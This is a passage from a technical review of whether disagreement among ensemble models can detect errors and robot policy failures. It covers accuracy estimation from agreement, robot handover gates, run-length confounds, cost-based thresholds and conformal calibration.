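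Forecast errors grew from the early to middle 21st century, and disagreement rose steadily from about 2040. Both increased more in the two ensembles whose training data ended in 1949 and 2024 than in the one trained on the later climate. Disagreement therefore reflected a lack of relevant data, as it should.

The members' own uncertainty was a much poorer guide. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly in the later climate even though the errors grew. A gate that relied on this uncertainty would have opened more often as the forecasts got worse.

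Disagreement here rose without a rise in the members' own uncertainty, unlike in Abe and colleagues' results. The kind of task probably explains the difference. A good classifier is nearly certain about most photographs, so unfamiliar ones can easily make it less certain. A forecast for next year is uncertain even in familiar conditions. McAfee and Barnes found that the link between disagreement and the members' own uncertainty weakened and then reversed as the forecasts reached further ahead. Disagreement may therefore add the most information beyond a single network's confidence when the task itself is noisy.

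Even in this favourable case, disagreement did not show how large the errors were. It rose by similar amounts whichever phase a forecast started from, but the errors grew most for forecasts that started from La Niña. McAfee and Barnes describe disagreement as a sign of harmful covariate shift, not a prediction of the resulting error. They add that it cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Their main results are also averages over many months and simulations, whereas a gate has to work on one input at a time.

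### Predicting average accuracy from agreement

Agreement between models has been most successful at estimating average error. In familiar conditions, two networks trained from different random seeds often disagree on about the same share of inputs as each gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues showed that this follows if the ensemble is well calibrated, a result known as the generalization-disagreement equality.

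The earlier example of well-calibrated votes to brake shows why. When a share p of the members would brake, braking is right in a share p of such cases. A randomly chosen member is wrong if it brakes when it should continue or continues when it should brake, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Two randomly chosen members also disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the disagreement rate gives an estimate of the error rate without labels. But this depends on calibration, which tends to fail under distribution shift.

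Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a related pattern that does not need calibration. They plotted the accuracy of each of hundreds of networks on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, and for many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. They also plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on familiar data against how often they agreed on shifted data. When the accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The lines appear after a probit transformation, which applies the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

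This makes it possible to estimate accuracy in new conditions from unlabelled data. Engineers measure how often their networks agree in old and new conditions, fit a line, and use it to convert each network's known accuracy in the old conditions to an estimate for the new ones. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear images has a transformed value of 1.645. The line converts this to 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to 88% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87%.

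On seven of the eight shifts where the pattern held, the best version of the method was off by an average of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, and on the eighth by 3.9. Using the raw agreement rate as the estimate, as the earlier equality suggests, gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same shifts.

The pattern fails for some shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals and photographs from different wildlife cameras, where the estimates were off by about 5 points. When the accuracies did not fall on a line, the agreements did not either, so engineers can check without labelled data whether the method applies. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. Baek and colleagues found the match only in neural networks, not in other classifiers such as random forests.

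### Why an accurate average does not make one action safe

An estimate of 88% accuracy does not show which 12% of the answers are wrong, and the same agreement rate is compatible with very different risks. Suppose two networks each label 90 of 100 images correctly and disagree on 10. Two extreme cases fit these figures:

| | Wrong on every disagreement | Wrong while agreeing | Errors a gate lets through |
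|---|---|---|---|
| No shared wrong answers | Both networks | Never | 0 of 90 |
| Many shared wrong answers | One of the two | 5 images | 5 of 90 |

The gate here opens whenever the networks agree. It would be perfect in one case and miss half of each network's errors in the other. Neither the accuracy nor the agreement rate would distinguish the two cases.

When a policy has only two options, such as braking or continuing, two networks that disagree cannot both be wrong. If the generalization-disagreement equality also holds, half of an average network's errors occur on inputs where a second network makes the same mistake. The condition that makes agreement a good estimate of average accuracy therefore guarantees that a gate based on agreement will miss some errors, unless the networks make none.

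An estimate of average accuracy is better suited to decisions about a whole fleet, such as whether to suspend service in a new city. It requires a large batch of inputs from the new conditions, which isn't available when the first unfamiliar image arrives.

### Copies of one pre-trained model

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained from scratch, but many current systems are made by lightly fine-tuning one large pre-trained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether copies fine-tuned from the same model still disagree enough.

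The experiments changed one source of randomness at a time. The copies had different random starting weights in the output layer, saw the training examples in a different order, or trained on different random tenths of the data. The table gives the average error in the estimated performance on shifted data, as a percentage of the true value:

| What differed between the copies | Damaged photographs | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Pairs of sentences |
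|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

When only the order or choice of data differed between copies, they agreed nearly as often on shifted data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had fallen. Accuracy estimates based on that agreement would be too optimistic. Networks trained from scratch for many passes through the data avoided this problem with any one of the three sources of randomness. For language tasks, copies fine-tuned from several different pre-trained models also worked.

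Someone who builds an ensemble from a pre-trained robot policy should therefore give each copy its own random output layer, rather than only shuffle the demonstrations. This extrapolates from experiments in which models predicted labels and answers to questions, not actions. Even with random output layers, the estimates for damaged photographs were off by almost 15%, so this precaution may not be enough.

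### How to read a result as a gate

A test on machine bearings shows how agreement can be informative and still unsafe to act on. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to recognize faults from short vibration recordings. The training recordings came from a machine turning at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, and the test recordings came from the same setup at 1,000. The classifiers were a random forest, a set of boosted decision trees and a logistic regression, so this was not a deep ensemble. All three used the same twelve features, and their averaged probabilities determined the final answer.

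The change of speed was disastrous. The combined answer was right 40.6% of the time, whereas always answering "no fault" would have been right 50.0% of the time. The table sorts the test recordings by how many of the three classifiers agreed with the final answer:

| Classifiers in agreement | Recordings | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,655 | 28.7% |
| 2 | 3,203 | 72.9% |
| 1 | 976 | 66.9% |
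| 0 | 25 | 64.0% |

A gate that accepts an answer only if all three classifiers agree would stop 86% of the wrong answers and let through 50% of the right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.68. It would cut the error rate from 59.4% overall to 28.7% among accepted answers. By these measures, agreement helps predict whether an answer is right. But 475 of the 1,655 accepted answers would still be wrong, which few operators could tolerate if each answer triggered an action.

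The agreement requirement cannot be made stricter, because three out of three is the maximum. Below that level, agreement does not consistently rank recordings by error, since recordings with one classifier in agreement had slightly fewer errors than recordings with two. Across all four levels, the counts imply an AUROC of about 0.67.

The reliability of a unanimous answer also depends on the conditions. On another set of bearing recordings, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues held out one motor load at a time. Speed varied by only about 4% across the loads. The combined answer was always right for three of the four loads. A team that tested its gate only on those three loads would have concluded that a unanimous answer is never wrong.

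Disagreement was the weakest of the scores compared. When each score was used to accept half of the answers, 52.1% of the accepted answers were right with disagreement, 55.8% with the entropy of the averaged prediction, and 57.5% with the logistic regression's own answers and confidence. The logistic regression performed best at the new speed, and averaging its predictions with those of two worse classifiers made them less useful. These figures come from a single recording per type of fault, cut into overlapping pieces, so small differences between scores may not hold on other machines.

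Disagreement between models trained on different features worked better. The team trained one logistic regression on the original features, which describe the shape of the vibration over time, and another on features of its frequencies. They scored each recording by how far apart the two models' probabilities were. This score ranked the first model's errors better than that model's own entropy did. When the team gave both models recordings from the other set of bearings, their agreement rate fell from 52.6% to 2.9%. The entropy of the original three-classifier ensemble also fell, as it would if the unfamiliar machine were easier to diagnose.

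## How well has disagreement caught the failures of robots?

Unlike a classifier's answer, a robot's run succeeds or fails as a whole, sometimes long after the decision that determined the outcome, so an alarm's timing matters as well as its accuracy. Early ensemble gates for robots were used during training and handed control to an expert when triggered.

### Handing control to an expert

A robot that learns by imitation drifts into situations that its demonstrations didn't cover. DAgger, a widely used training method, lets the learner act, records what an expert would have done in each situation it reaches, and trains it again on the larger dataset. The half-trained learner may crash during training. A variant called SafeDAgger reduces this danger by letting the learner act only when its action is close to the expert's.

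Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, objected that no single distance suits every situation, because a deviation that is harmless in open space can cause a collision beside a wall. They made the learner an ensemble and added a condition on its disagreement. If ā is the members' average action, σ² their variance and a* the expert's action, the learner acts only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

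The condition on σ² is a disagreement gate. It is based on the assumption that experts avoid danger, so states unlike their demonstrations are more likely to be near it.

To compare the two conditions, Menda and colleagues trained ten networks to balance a pendulum and chose τ and χ so that each condition, used alone, let the learner act in the same share of states. The variance condition let it act mostly near the training data, while the distance condition also let it act in scattered states where learner and expert happened to agree. On a simulated running robot, the variance condition produced a better policy for the same level of safety, and using both conditions was better still.

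A deployed robot can usually check only the ensemble's variance. Checking the distance between the policy's action and the expert's requires the expert's action at every step, and if that were available, the robot could simply use it.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, pointed out that some familiar situations are dangerous too. A robot that feeds someone may have seen many demonstrations of a spoon approaching a mouth, so the ensemble members agree, but a small error there matters more than a large one in free space. They kept the variance as a measure of novelty and trained a separate network to estimate risk:

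risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q is the estimated probability that the robot reaches its goal after taking action a in state s, discounted for delay. The robot asks for help if either the novelty or the risk is too high. It needs both scores because the risk network also learns from data and is unreliable in unfamiliar states. The person hands control back once the robot's action is close to theirs and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which keeps control from switching back and forth repeatedly.

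The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask for help, say on 1% of time steps, and the software sets each score's threshold so that 1% of earlier steps exceed it. Either score can trigger a request, so the combined rate on those steps is between 1% and 2%. This limits the supervisor's workload but not the failure rate, because a poor robot would ask no more often than a nearly perfect one.

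With this gate active after training, the robot succeeded in every trial at inserting a simulated peg and routing a real cable. Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. The robots did 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better at the concentration task. These figures include the benefit of human help and the risk estimate, so they don't show how well the ensemble's variance would have worked alone.

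### Two policies compared during a run

Römer and colleagues tested disagreement alone on recent robot policies. They used velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the score described earlier that compares how two flow-matching policies turn the same noise into actions. There were three tests:

- In Push-T, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Conditions were the same as in training, but the policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 20% of runs.
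- In LIBERO-Plus, a simulated arm does ten long household tasks with a moved camera, different lighting, noisy sensors or other changes. The policy succeeded in 49% of runs.
- A real arm placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls, and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background. It succeeded in 56% of runs.

For each task, the team took 10 or 20 successful runs in familiar conditions and set a threshold that about 90% of those runs never exceeded. They used no examples of failure.

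| Test | Failures caught | Successes let through | Balanced accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 38% | 89% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92% | 66% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Real arm | 60% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Average | 63% | 81% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Disagreement's main advantage is that it let through 81% of successful runs. The strongest competitor on average, which measured how unfamiliar the robot's observations were, let through 58%, and a similar detector let through 54%, because both often raised alarms about changes that the policy could handle.

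However, the two detectors of unfamiliar observations caught slightly more failures, about 70% on average, and caught them much earlier. On the real arm, correct alarms from disagreement came on average after 51% of the length of the longest run, compared with 14% for the strongest competitor. Römer and colleagues also used a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms, on which the two methods were almost level over the three tests, at 0.60 and 0.59. The earlier detector may be the better choice if the fallback is a brief pause, because false alarms then do little harm, but if the fallback is a person, disagreement would waste less of their time.

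Disagreement missed 62% of the failures in Push-T, where nothing had changed since training, and 70% in the drawer task on the real arm. In the drawer task, its balanced accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the strongest competitor. That task requires the robot to pull a Lego brick off a plate, so a slightly wrong grip may be enough to make it fail. The team did not explain the result, but they acknowledge that a scene can look simple and still be hard because of the way objects touch. Two policies could agree closely on a grip that slips. ThriftyDAgger has a separate risk estimate for this kind of failure.

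The per-task results on the real arm are also rough, because the 152 runs included only 67 failures, or about 22 per task.

### More members, or fewer

Adding members improved detection on the real arm, but at a considerable cost in time:

| What the score compares | Balanced accuracy | Time added to each plan |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two policies | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two policies, at a single point on one path | 0.70 | 32 ms |
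| One policy and a copy with noise in its weights | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The four-member version more than doubles the planning time. Extra members made little difference to the ranking of whole tasks by difficulty. Two members may therefore be enough to decide where a robot needs more training, but too few for the best possible gate.

The noisy copy needs no training, and it scored only five points lower than a real second policy. But its balanced accuracy depended on the amount of noise. It was between 0.66 and 0.68 in the range that worked, and with the strongest noise it fell below 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Römer and colleagues also tried a more principled method, drawing a second policy from an approximate probability distribution over the last layer's weights. For ranking tasks, this did much worse than training a second policy. It also took about five hours per checkpoint, compared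 with 30 minutes to fine-tune another ensemble member.

In the LIBERO ranking tests, the ensemble members started from the same pre-trained model and were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations in different orders. They disagreed enough to rank tasks, although the fine-tuned classifiers in the previous section agreed too often when only the data order differed. The classifier results may therefore be too pessimistic for robot policies, at least for ranking tasks.

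### Counting demonstrations works as well

When Keller and colleagues repeated the ranking test, the number of demonstrations for each task predicted its failure rate at least as well as disagreement did. The count predicted best before any further training, with a correlation of 0.94. At that stage, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the three tasks with demonstrations and almost never on the other seven.

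The count is useful for comparison, but it cannot replace an uncertainty score because a new task in someone's home has no label.

The same study asked whether coverage could be measured without a second policy. Its score compares a robot's internal features for a new observation, z, with those for its training observations. The similarity of two observations is

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

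where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If there were only one training observation z₁, the score would be

u(z) = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + λ)

with λ a small constant such as 0.001. The score is then about 0.001 at the training observation, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. With many training observations, a matrix version of the formula accounts for the overlap between them. The calculation does not use any actions, so it measures only how well the demonstrations cover a situation.

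This coverage score, listed as kernel variance in the earlier comparison, ranked tasks about as well as disagreement. Computing it for 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 38.8 minutes for VFD. For ranking tasks, the second policy therefore seems to be a slow way to measure how well the demonstrations cover a scene.

Such a ranking is still useful, especially for deciding which demonstrations to collect next. On the real arm, Römer and colleagues reached a 47% success rate with 150 demonstrations chosen by disagreement, compared with 39% for random choice, the best alternative they tried there. In simulation, Keller and colleagues reached 61.9% with disagreement, 65.7% with the coverage score and 54.7% with random choice. They trained only three times with each method, so the gap between disagreement and coverage could be due to chance. Choosing by disagreement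 also sometimes led to requests for the same demonstration twice, which never happened with the coverage score.

### Why so much of the outcome was unpredictable

In tests by Keller and colleagues, disagreement measured before a run was barely better than guessing at predicting failures among runs of the same task, with an AUROC of 0.55. The better of their two coverage scores reached 0.61.

To find out how much of this was due to flaws in the scores, they ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task and split the variance of the outcomes into three parts: differences between tasks, repeatable differences between starting positions within a task, and variation between runs from the same position.

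Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of runs from position A and 50% of runs from position B. With equal numbers of runs from each, its overall success rate is 70%. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of a single outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each position's success rate is 0.2 away from the average, which accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the variance. The remaining 0.17, which is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, is due to chance. Even a score equal to the true failure rate of each position would explain only 19% of the variance and have an AUROC of 0.74.

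Three runs also give a noisy estimate of a position's success rate. In the example, the variance of that noise would average 0.17/3, or about 0.06, which is more than the real difference of 0.04. The team therefore subtracted an estimate of this noise, so as not to mistake it for a repeatable difference. They found:

| Source of variation in success | At the start | After ten rounds of extra training |
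|---|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Repeatable differences between starting positions | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Differences between runs from the same position | Roughly a fifth | 44% |

At the start, a score that only distinguished one task from another could predict most of the predictable variation. Even after extra training, almost half of the total variation could not be predicted by any score taken before the run.

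Chance is only part of the explanation, however. In another test, Keller and colleagues ranked starting positions within each task by risk and handed the riskiest ones to a stronger policy. They measured the improvement on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the best choice in hindsight gets 1. Ranking by disagreement got 0.07, and ranking by the better coverage score got 0.11. Running each policy once from every position and ranking by the difference in outcome got 0.27, which shows that some of the differences were repeatable. Disagreement produced only about a quarter of that improvement.

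### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

The standard starting positions in these tests differ only slightly. Keller and colleagues therefore made larger changes, such as rewording the instruction, dimming the lights or covering an object, and trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks. Disagreement separated failures from successes within a task with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.79 for the better coverage score. On the handover scale, disagreement rose from 0.07 to 0.40.

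Disagreement was good at detecting some changes that made the policy fail most of the time. The policy never succeeded with the wrist camera blacked out, and disagreement detected this change every time. Strongly rewording the instruction cut success from 79% in unchanged conditions to 13%, and disagreement distinguished reworded instructions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.95.

Across all the changes, those that were easier to detect generally did more harm, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79. But among the changes that the better coverage score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some rearranged scenes were only moderately detectable but lowered the success rate by about 40 points. Mild image noise made the wrist camera's view look unfamiliar but caused no observed loss of success.

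A policy can fail in familiar conditions for ordinary reasons, such as an imprecise grip. It can also succeed in unfamiliar conditions if the change doesn't affect what it needs to do. Unfamiliar conditions are still a reason to be careful, but whether they cause harm depends on how the policy responds.

Whether closing a gate helps also depends on the fallback. The stronger policy in this experiment had trained on the same kinds of changes and succeeded in 58% of runs with strongly reworded instructions. But when something partly hid the target object, it did 9 points worse than the original policy, so handing over to it would have been a mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether handing over would help with changes that neither policy had seen.

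### How the two studies fit together

Römer and colleagues report useful failure detection, while Keller and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, but the two studies measured different things. Römer and colleagues followed the score throughout a run, mostly in altered scenes. Keller and colleagues used a single observation from before the run started, in scenes that were nearly alike.

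Counting demonstrations cannot explain the detection results either. Every task in those tests had demonstrations and its own threshold, so recognizing the task would not have helped detect failures.

Disagreement caught failures well in both the altered household scenes of LIBERO-Plus and the scenes that Keller and colleagues altered. In Push-T, where conditions did not change, it caught fewer than four failures in ten. Both studies suggest that disagreement is useful for detecting visible departures from the training data, but much less useful for telling a good run of a familiar task from a bad one.

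### Disturbing the weights of one policy

Training and running a second copy is expensive for the largest robot models. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a more elaborate version of the noisy copy. They make each variant of a policy by changing selected weight matrices W to

W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are random matrices with only 64 columns each. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, A and B contain about 262,000 numbers, whereas changing every weight independently would take 4.2 million.

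The original policy controls the robot while four variants process the same observations. All five start from the same noise, so any difference between their actions comes from their weights. Each variant keeps the same weights for the whole run, so it behaves like one consistent alternative policy. The score is the variance of the five policies' actions, averaged over the last five decisions.

Lee and Har tested this on 6,000 simulated runs of π0.5, a flow-matching robot policy, after moving objects, changing the surroundings or altering the objects' appearance. Their method had the highest average AUROC and balanced accuracy of the five they compared. But the results varied widely. The table shows three sets of tasks with moved objects, next to a method that draws five plans from the unchanged policy and measures their spread:

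| Set of tasks | Disturbed weights: AUROC | Disturbed weights: balanced accuracy | Repeated plans: AUROC | Repeated plans: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.961 | 0.902 | 0.943 | 0.883 |
| Different objects | 0.640 | 0.613 | 0.484 | 0.509 |
| Different goals | 0.891 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.740 |

On the spatial tasks, the spread of one policy's own plans worked nearly as well as disturbing the weights, even though it mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. On the tasks with different objects, disturbing the weights was clearly better, but still too weak for a dependable gate. The comparison did not include separately trained policies, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by disturbing one policy's weights instead of training several policies. In the earlier real-arm test, which used a simpler kind of noise, the loss was five points.

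### Long runs look like failures

To compute AUROC, this study rated each run by its highest score. Römer and colleagues similarly counted a run as flagged if an alarm occurred at any point. Both choices can make a detector look better than it is, because failed runs usually last longer and so have more chances to score high or trigger an alarm.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found this problem in their own results. Their simulator ends a run as soon as the robot completes the task, but lets a failing robot continue until the time limit. Successful runs had a median of 13 planning decisions, and failed runs had a median of 28. The number of decisions alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. That number can't serve as a warning, because it is known only when the run is over.

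Even random noise would appear to detect failures in such a test. Suppose the score is pure noise, drawn once per decision, and the test uses its highest value in each run. If a failed run has 28 decisions and a successful one has 13, the failed run has the higher maximum with probability 28/41, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. If the score exceeds its threshold on 5% of decisions, the test flags 76% of failed runs and passes 51% of successful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.64.

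Li and colleagues compared four scores for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that plans eight actions at a time. They computed the AUROC once over whole runs and once over only the first five decisions, which every run reached:

| Score | Whole run | First five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings of the instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between slightly altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
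| Disagreement after adding noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Change from one plan to the next | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so the figures for the first five decisions are too uncertain to rule out a useful signal. The team therefore repeated the test with a distracting mug in the scene, which led to 51 failures. At each decision, they compared only the runs still in progress, so all had lasted equally long.

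Disagreement between rewordings predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first decision to the seventh, while the other scores were no better than chance. By the twelfth decision, the scores based on noise inside the network and on changes of plan had overtaken it, reaching 0.70 to 0.79, but those figures come from only 85 to 175 runs, many of them slow successes. The amount of disagreement did not indicate how well it predicted failure. Altered images caused about four times as much disagreement as rewordings, but that disagreement did not predict failure early on.

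Li and colleagues did not check whether other published detectors have the same problem. In Römer and colleagues' experiments, a failing run may well have had more chances to cross the threshold than a successful one. All the methods they compared would have shared that advantage, so it is more likely to have raised the 72% than to explain the whole eight-point lead. On Lee and Har's tasks with different objects, three of the five methods had an AUROC below 0.5, so run length does not always dominate the result. The scores that Keller and colleagues took before a run cannot benefit from its length.

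Comparing runs at the same moment is also closer to what a gate does, because a gate must decide during a run, without knowing how long the run will last.

### Acting on the consensus

An ensemble could also choose the action instead of only judging it. Li and colleagues tested this with an older policy, OpenVLA, by giving it four wordings of the same instruction: the exact sentence from training and three rewordings. The robot then carried out the medoid, the proposed action with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike an average, the medoid is always an action that the policy proposed, so the robot would avoid steering between two good options.

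| Action carried out | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The one for the training instruction | 85.6% |
| Medoid of four random samples for the training instruction | 86.4% |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three rewordings | 68.8% |
| Medoid of the three rewordings alone | 53.2% |
| The one for a single rewording | 47.6% |

Using the consensus action lowered the success rate by almost 17 percentage points. In 72% of decisions, the most central action came from a reworded instruction, which the policy followed less well than the training instruction. Taking the medoid of four samples for the training instruction did not lower the success rate, so the ensemble members caused the drop, not the method of combining them.

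Combining members reduces their random errors, as in the earlier model of shared and private errors. But each wording also causes a consistent error, and combining members reduces these errors only if they happen to cancel. Here one member had a much smaller error than the rest, and the errors did not cancel enough for the consensus to match it.

Some of the disagreement may have been justified. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the rewordings across the experiments changed the task, although a language model had approved them. Leaving out those rewordings did not change the measured losses much.

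These members were one policy given different instructions, so the result does not show that combining equally good, separately trained policies is harmful. But if one policy is known to be better, it should stay in control, and the others should be used only to compute the score. The team also tried using the action for the training instruction unless it was an outlier among the four actions. This succeeded 83.2% of the time, which was not measurably different from ignoring the rewordings.

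Extra training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions stopped rewordings from lowering OpenVLA's success rate. The same amount of extra training with the original instructions left a loss of 32 points. Training on the reworded instructions also reduced disagreement between wordings from 0.281 to 0.204, and acting on the consensus no longer did harm.

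## How is the threshold set, and what guarantee survives a shift?

In the three robot tests by Römer and colleagues, between 44% and 80% of runs failed. A policy that someone is willing to deploy should fail far less often, so at the same detection and false-alarm rates, a smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a policy would fail in 1% of 10,000 runs. Its gate performs as disagreement did on average in those tests, catching 63% of failures and letting 81% of successes through:

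| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closes | 63 | 1,881 | 1,944 |
| Gate stays open | 37 | 8,019 | 8,056 |

Only 63 of the 1,944 alarms, about 3%, are true. If 44% of runs failed, as on the real arm, about 70% of the same gate's alarms would be true. Balanced accuracy is the same in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

The gate still reduces the failure rate among the runs it lets through from 1% to 0.46%. But it interrupts almost one run in five, and a supervisor who finds nothing wrong in 97% of those interruptions may stop looking carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the gate would have to catch the same 63 failures while letting 99.4% of successes through.

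### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. The basic rule is to abstain when the risk of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

For a gate, let p be the probability that a run will fail, given its score, and M the cost of a missed failure. Staying open costs pM on average. Closing costs R for the fallback, plus A for the disruption if the run would have succeeded. The gate should therefore close when pM > R + (1 − p)A, which is the same as

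p > (R + A) / (M + A)

Suppose the fallback costs $4 in operator time, a false alarm wastes another $6 of work, and a missed failure costs $500. The gate should then close when the risk of failure exceeds 10/506, or about 2%. Over the 10,000 runs above, failures would cost $50,000 without a gate. With the gate, missed failures, fallbacks and wasted work would cost $37,562. If a missed failure cost only $200, the gate would raise the total from $20,000 to $26,462. With this threshold, the gate saves money only if a missed failure costs more than about $303.

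A different threshold might do better. The next table assumes that the scores of successful and failed runs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 81% and 63% above. It also allows for a fallback that fails with probability q, which adds qM to the cost of closing:

| Cost of a missed failure | Fallback fails | Gate closes at a risk above | Failures caught | Successes let through |
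|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | never | 17.9% | 3% | 99.9% |
| $500 | never | 2.0% | 51% | 88% |
| $5,000 | never | 0.2% | 97% | 23% |
| $500 | 5% of the time | 6.9% | 15% | 99% |

In the last row, the fallback fails more often than the policy does on an average run, so handing over to it is worthwhile only for the few runs that look much riskier than usual.

The best threshold also depends on the failure rate. If a change in conditions raised that rate from 1% to 20% and left both bell curves where they were, the best threshold for a $500 failure and a reliable fallback would let through only 7% of successes, which is close to taking the policy out of service. But the operator couldn't tell from the scores of individual runs that the threshold should move, because the same score would now mean a higher risk than before.

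### A threshold from successful runs

The cost rule needs an estimate of risk for every score, and therefore examples of failure, which are expensive to collect on a real robot. Split conformal prediction can set a threshold from successful runs alone. The procedure is short:

1. Set aside n successful runs that played no part in training the policy or the score.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
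3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest of the n recorded values as the threshold.

Suppose nine successful runs have highest scores of 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, and the acceptable false-alarm rate is 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 2.3. If a new successful run is like the other nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 2.3 only if it takes one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 20%.

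Nine runs are too few for a 5% rate, because k would be 10 and there are only nine values. A 5% rate requires at least 19 runs, and with 19 the threshold is the largest value. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this design, with 19 successful runs per task.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. With ten runs, the ordinary 90% quantile is the ninth smallest value, and a new run's value exceeds it with probability 2/11, or 18%, instead of the intended 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and so treats its error level as approximate.

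Even with the correction, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs a team might have collected. The true rate for a particular set exceeds 10% if all 19 runs miss the top tenth of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

A constant threshold can also suit some parts of a task badly. If scores are always high while the robot grips an object, the threshold must be above that peak, and it may then miss a strange movement on the way there. *Foresight* (2026) therefore uses a threshold that varies with time t:

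δₜ = μₜ + q σₜ

μₜ is the average score of the successful runs at time t, and σₜ measures the spread of those scores. The method still reduces each run to a single number, the largest value of (score − μₜ)/σₜ at any time, and takes q as a quantile of those numbers.

### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. A distribution shift violates this assumption. If dimmer lighting added 0.7 to every score in the nine-run example, four of the nine successful runs would exceed 2.3, so the false-alarm rate would be closer to 44% than 20%.

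The earlier results of Römer and colleagues fit this pattern. They set their thresholds to let through about 90% of successful runs. The thresholds let through 89% in the unchanged Push-T but only 66% in the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus.

A shift can do more harm if it lowers the disagreement scores or leaves them unchanged than if it raises them. If a policy starts to fail while the ensemble members still agree, the gate misses the failures even though the false-alarm rate stays within its limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors large robot policies, provides only this kind of false-alarm guarantee and treats exchangeability as approximate for tasks outside its calibration set.

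The steps within a run are not independent either. Nineteen runs of 500 steps give 9,500 scores, but neighbouring camera images are almost identical, and one clumsy grip can produce 50 high scores in a row. A limit on false alarms per step would also be of little use, because even if steps were independent, a 5% rate per step would cause at least one false alarm in 99.4% of 100-step runs. The procedure therefore uses each run's highest score. Agia proves a false-alarm bound for whole runs this way, provided that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

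Separate runs can also differ systematically. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior as reasons such guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment.

### Limiting unsafe actions instead

In *BOKBO* (May 2026), Singh, Happi and colleagues tried to limit the unsafe actions a robot carries out. That goal is closer to a gate's purpose, but the method requires calibration examples labelled safe or unsafe.

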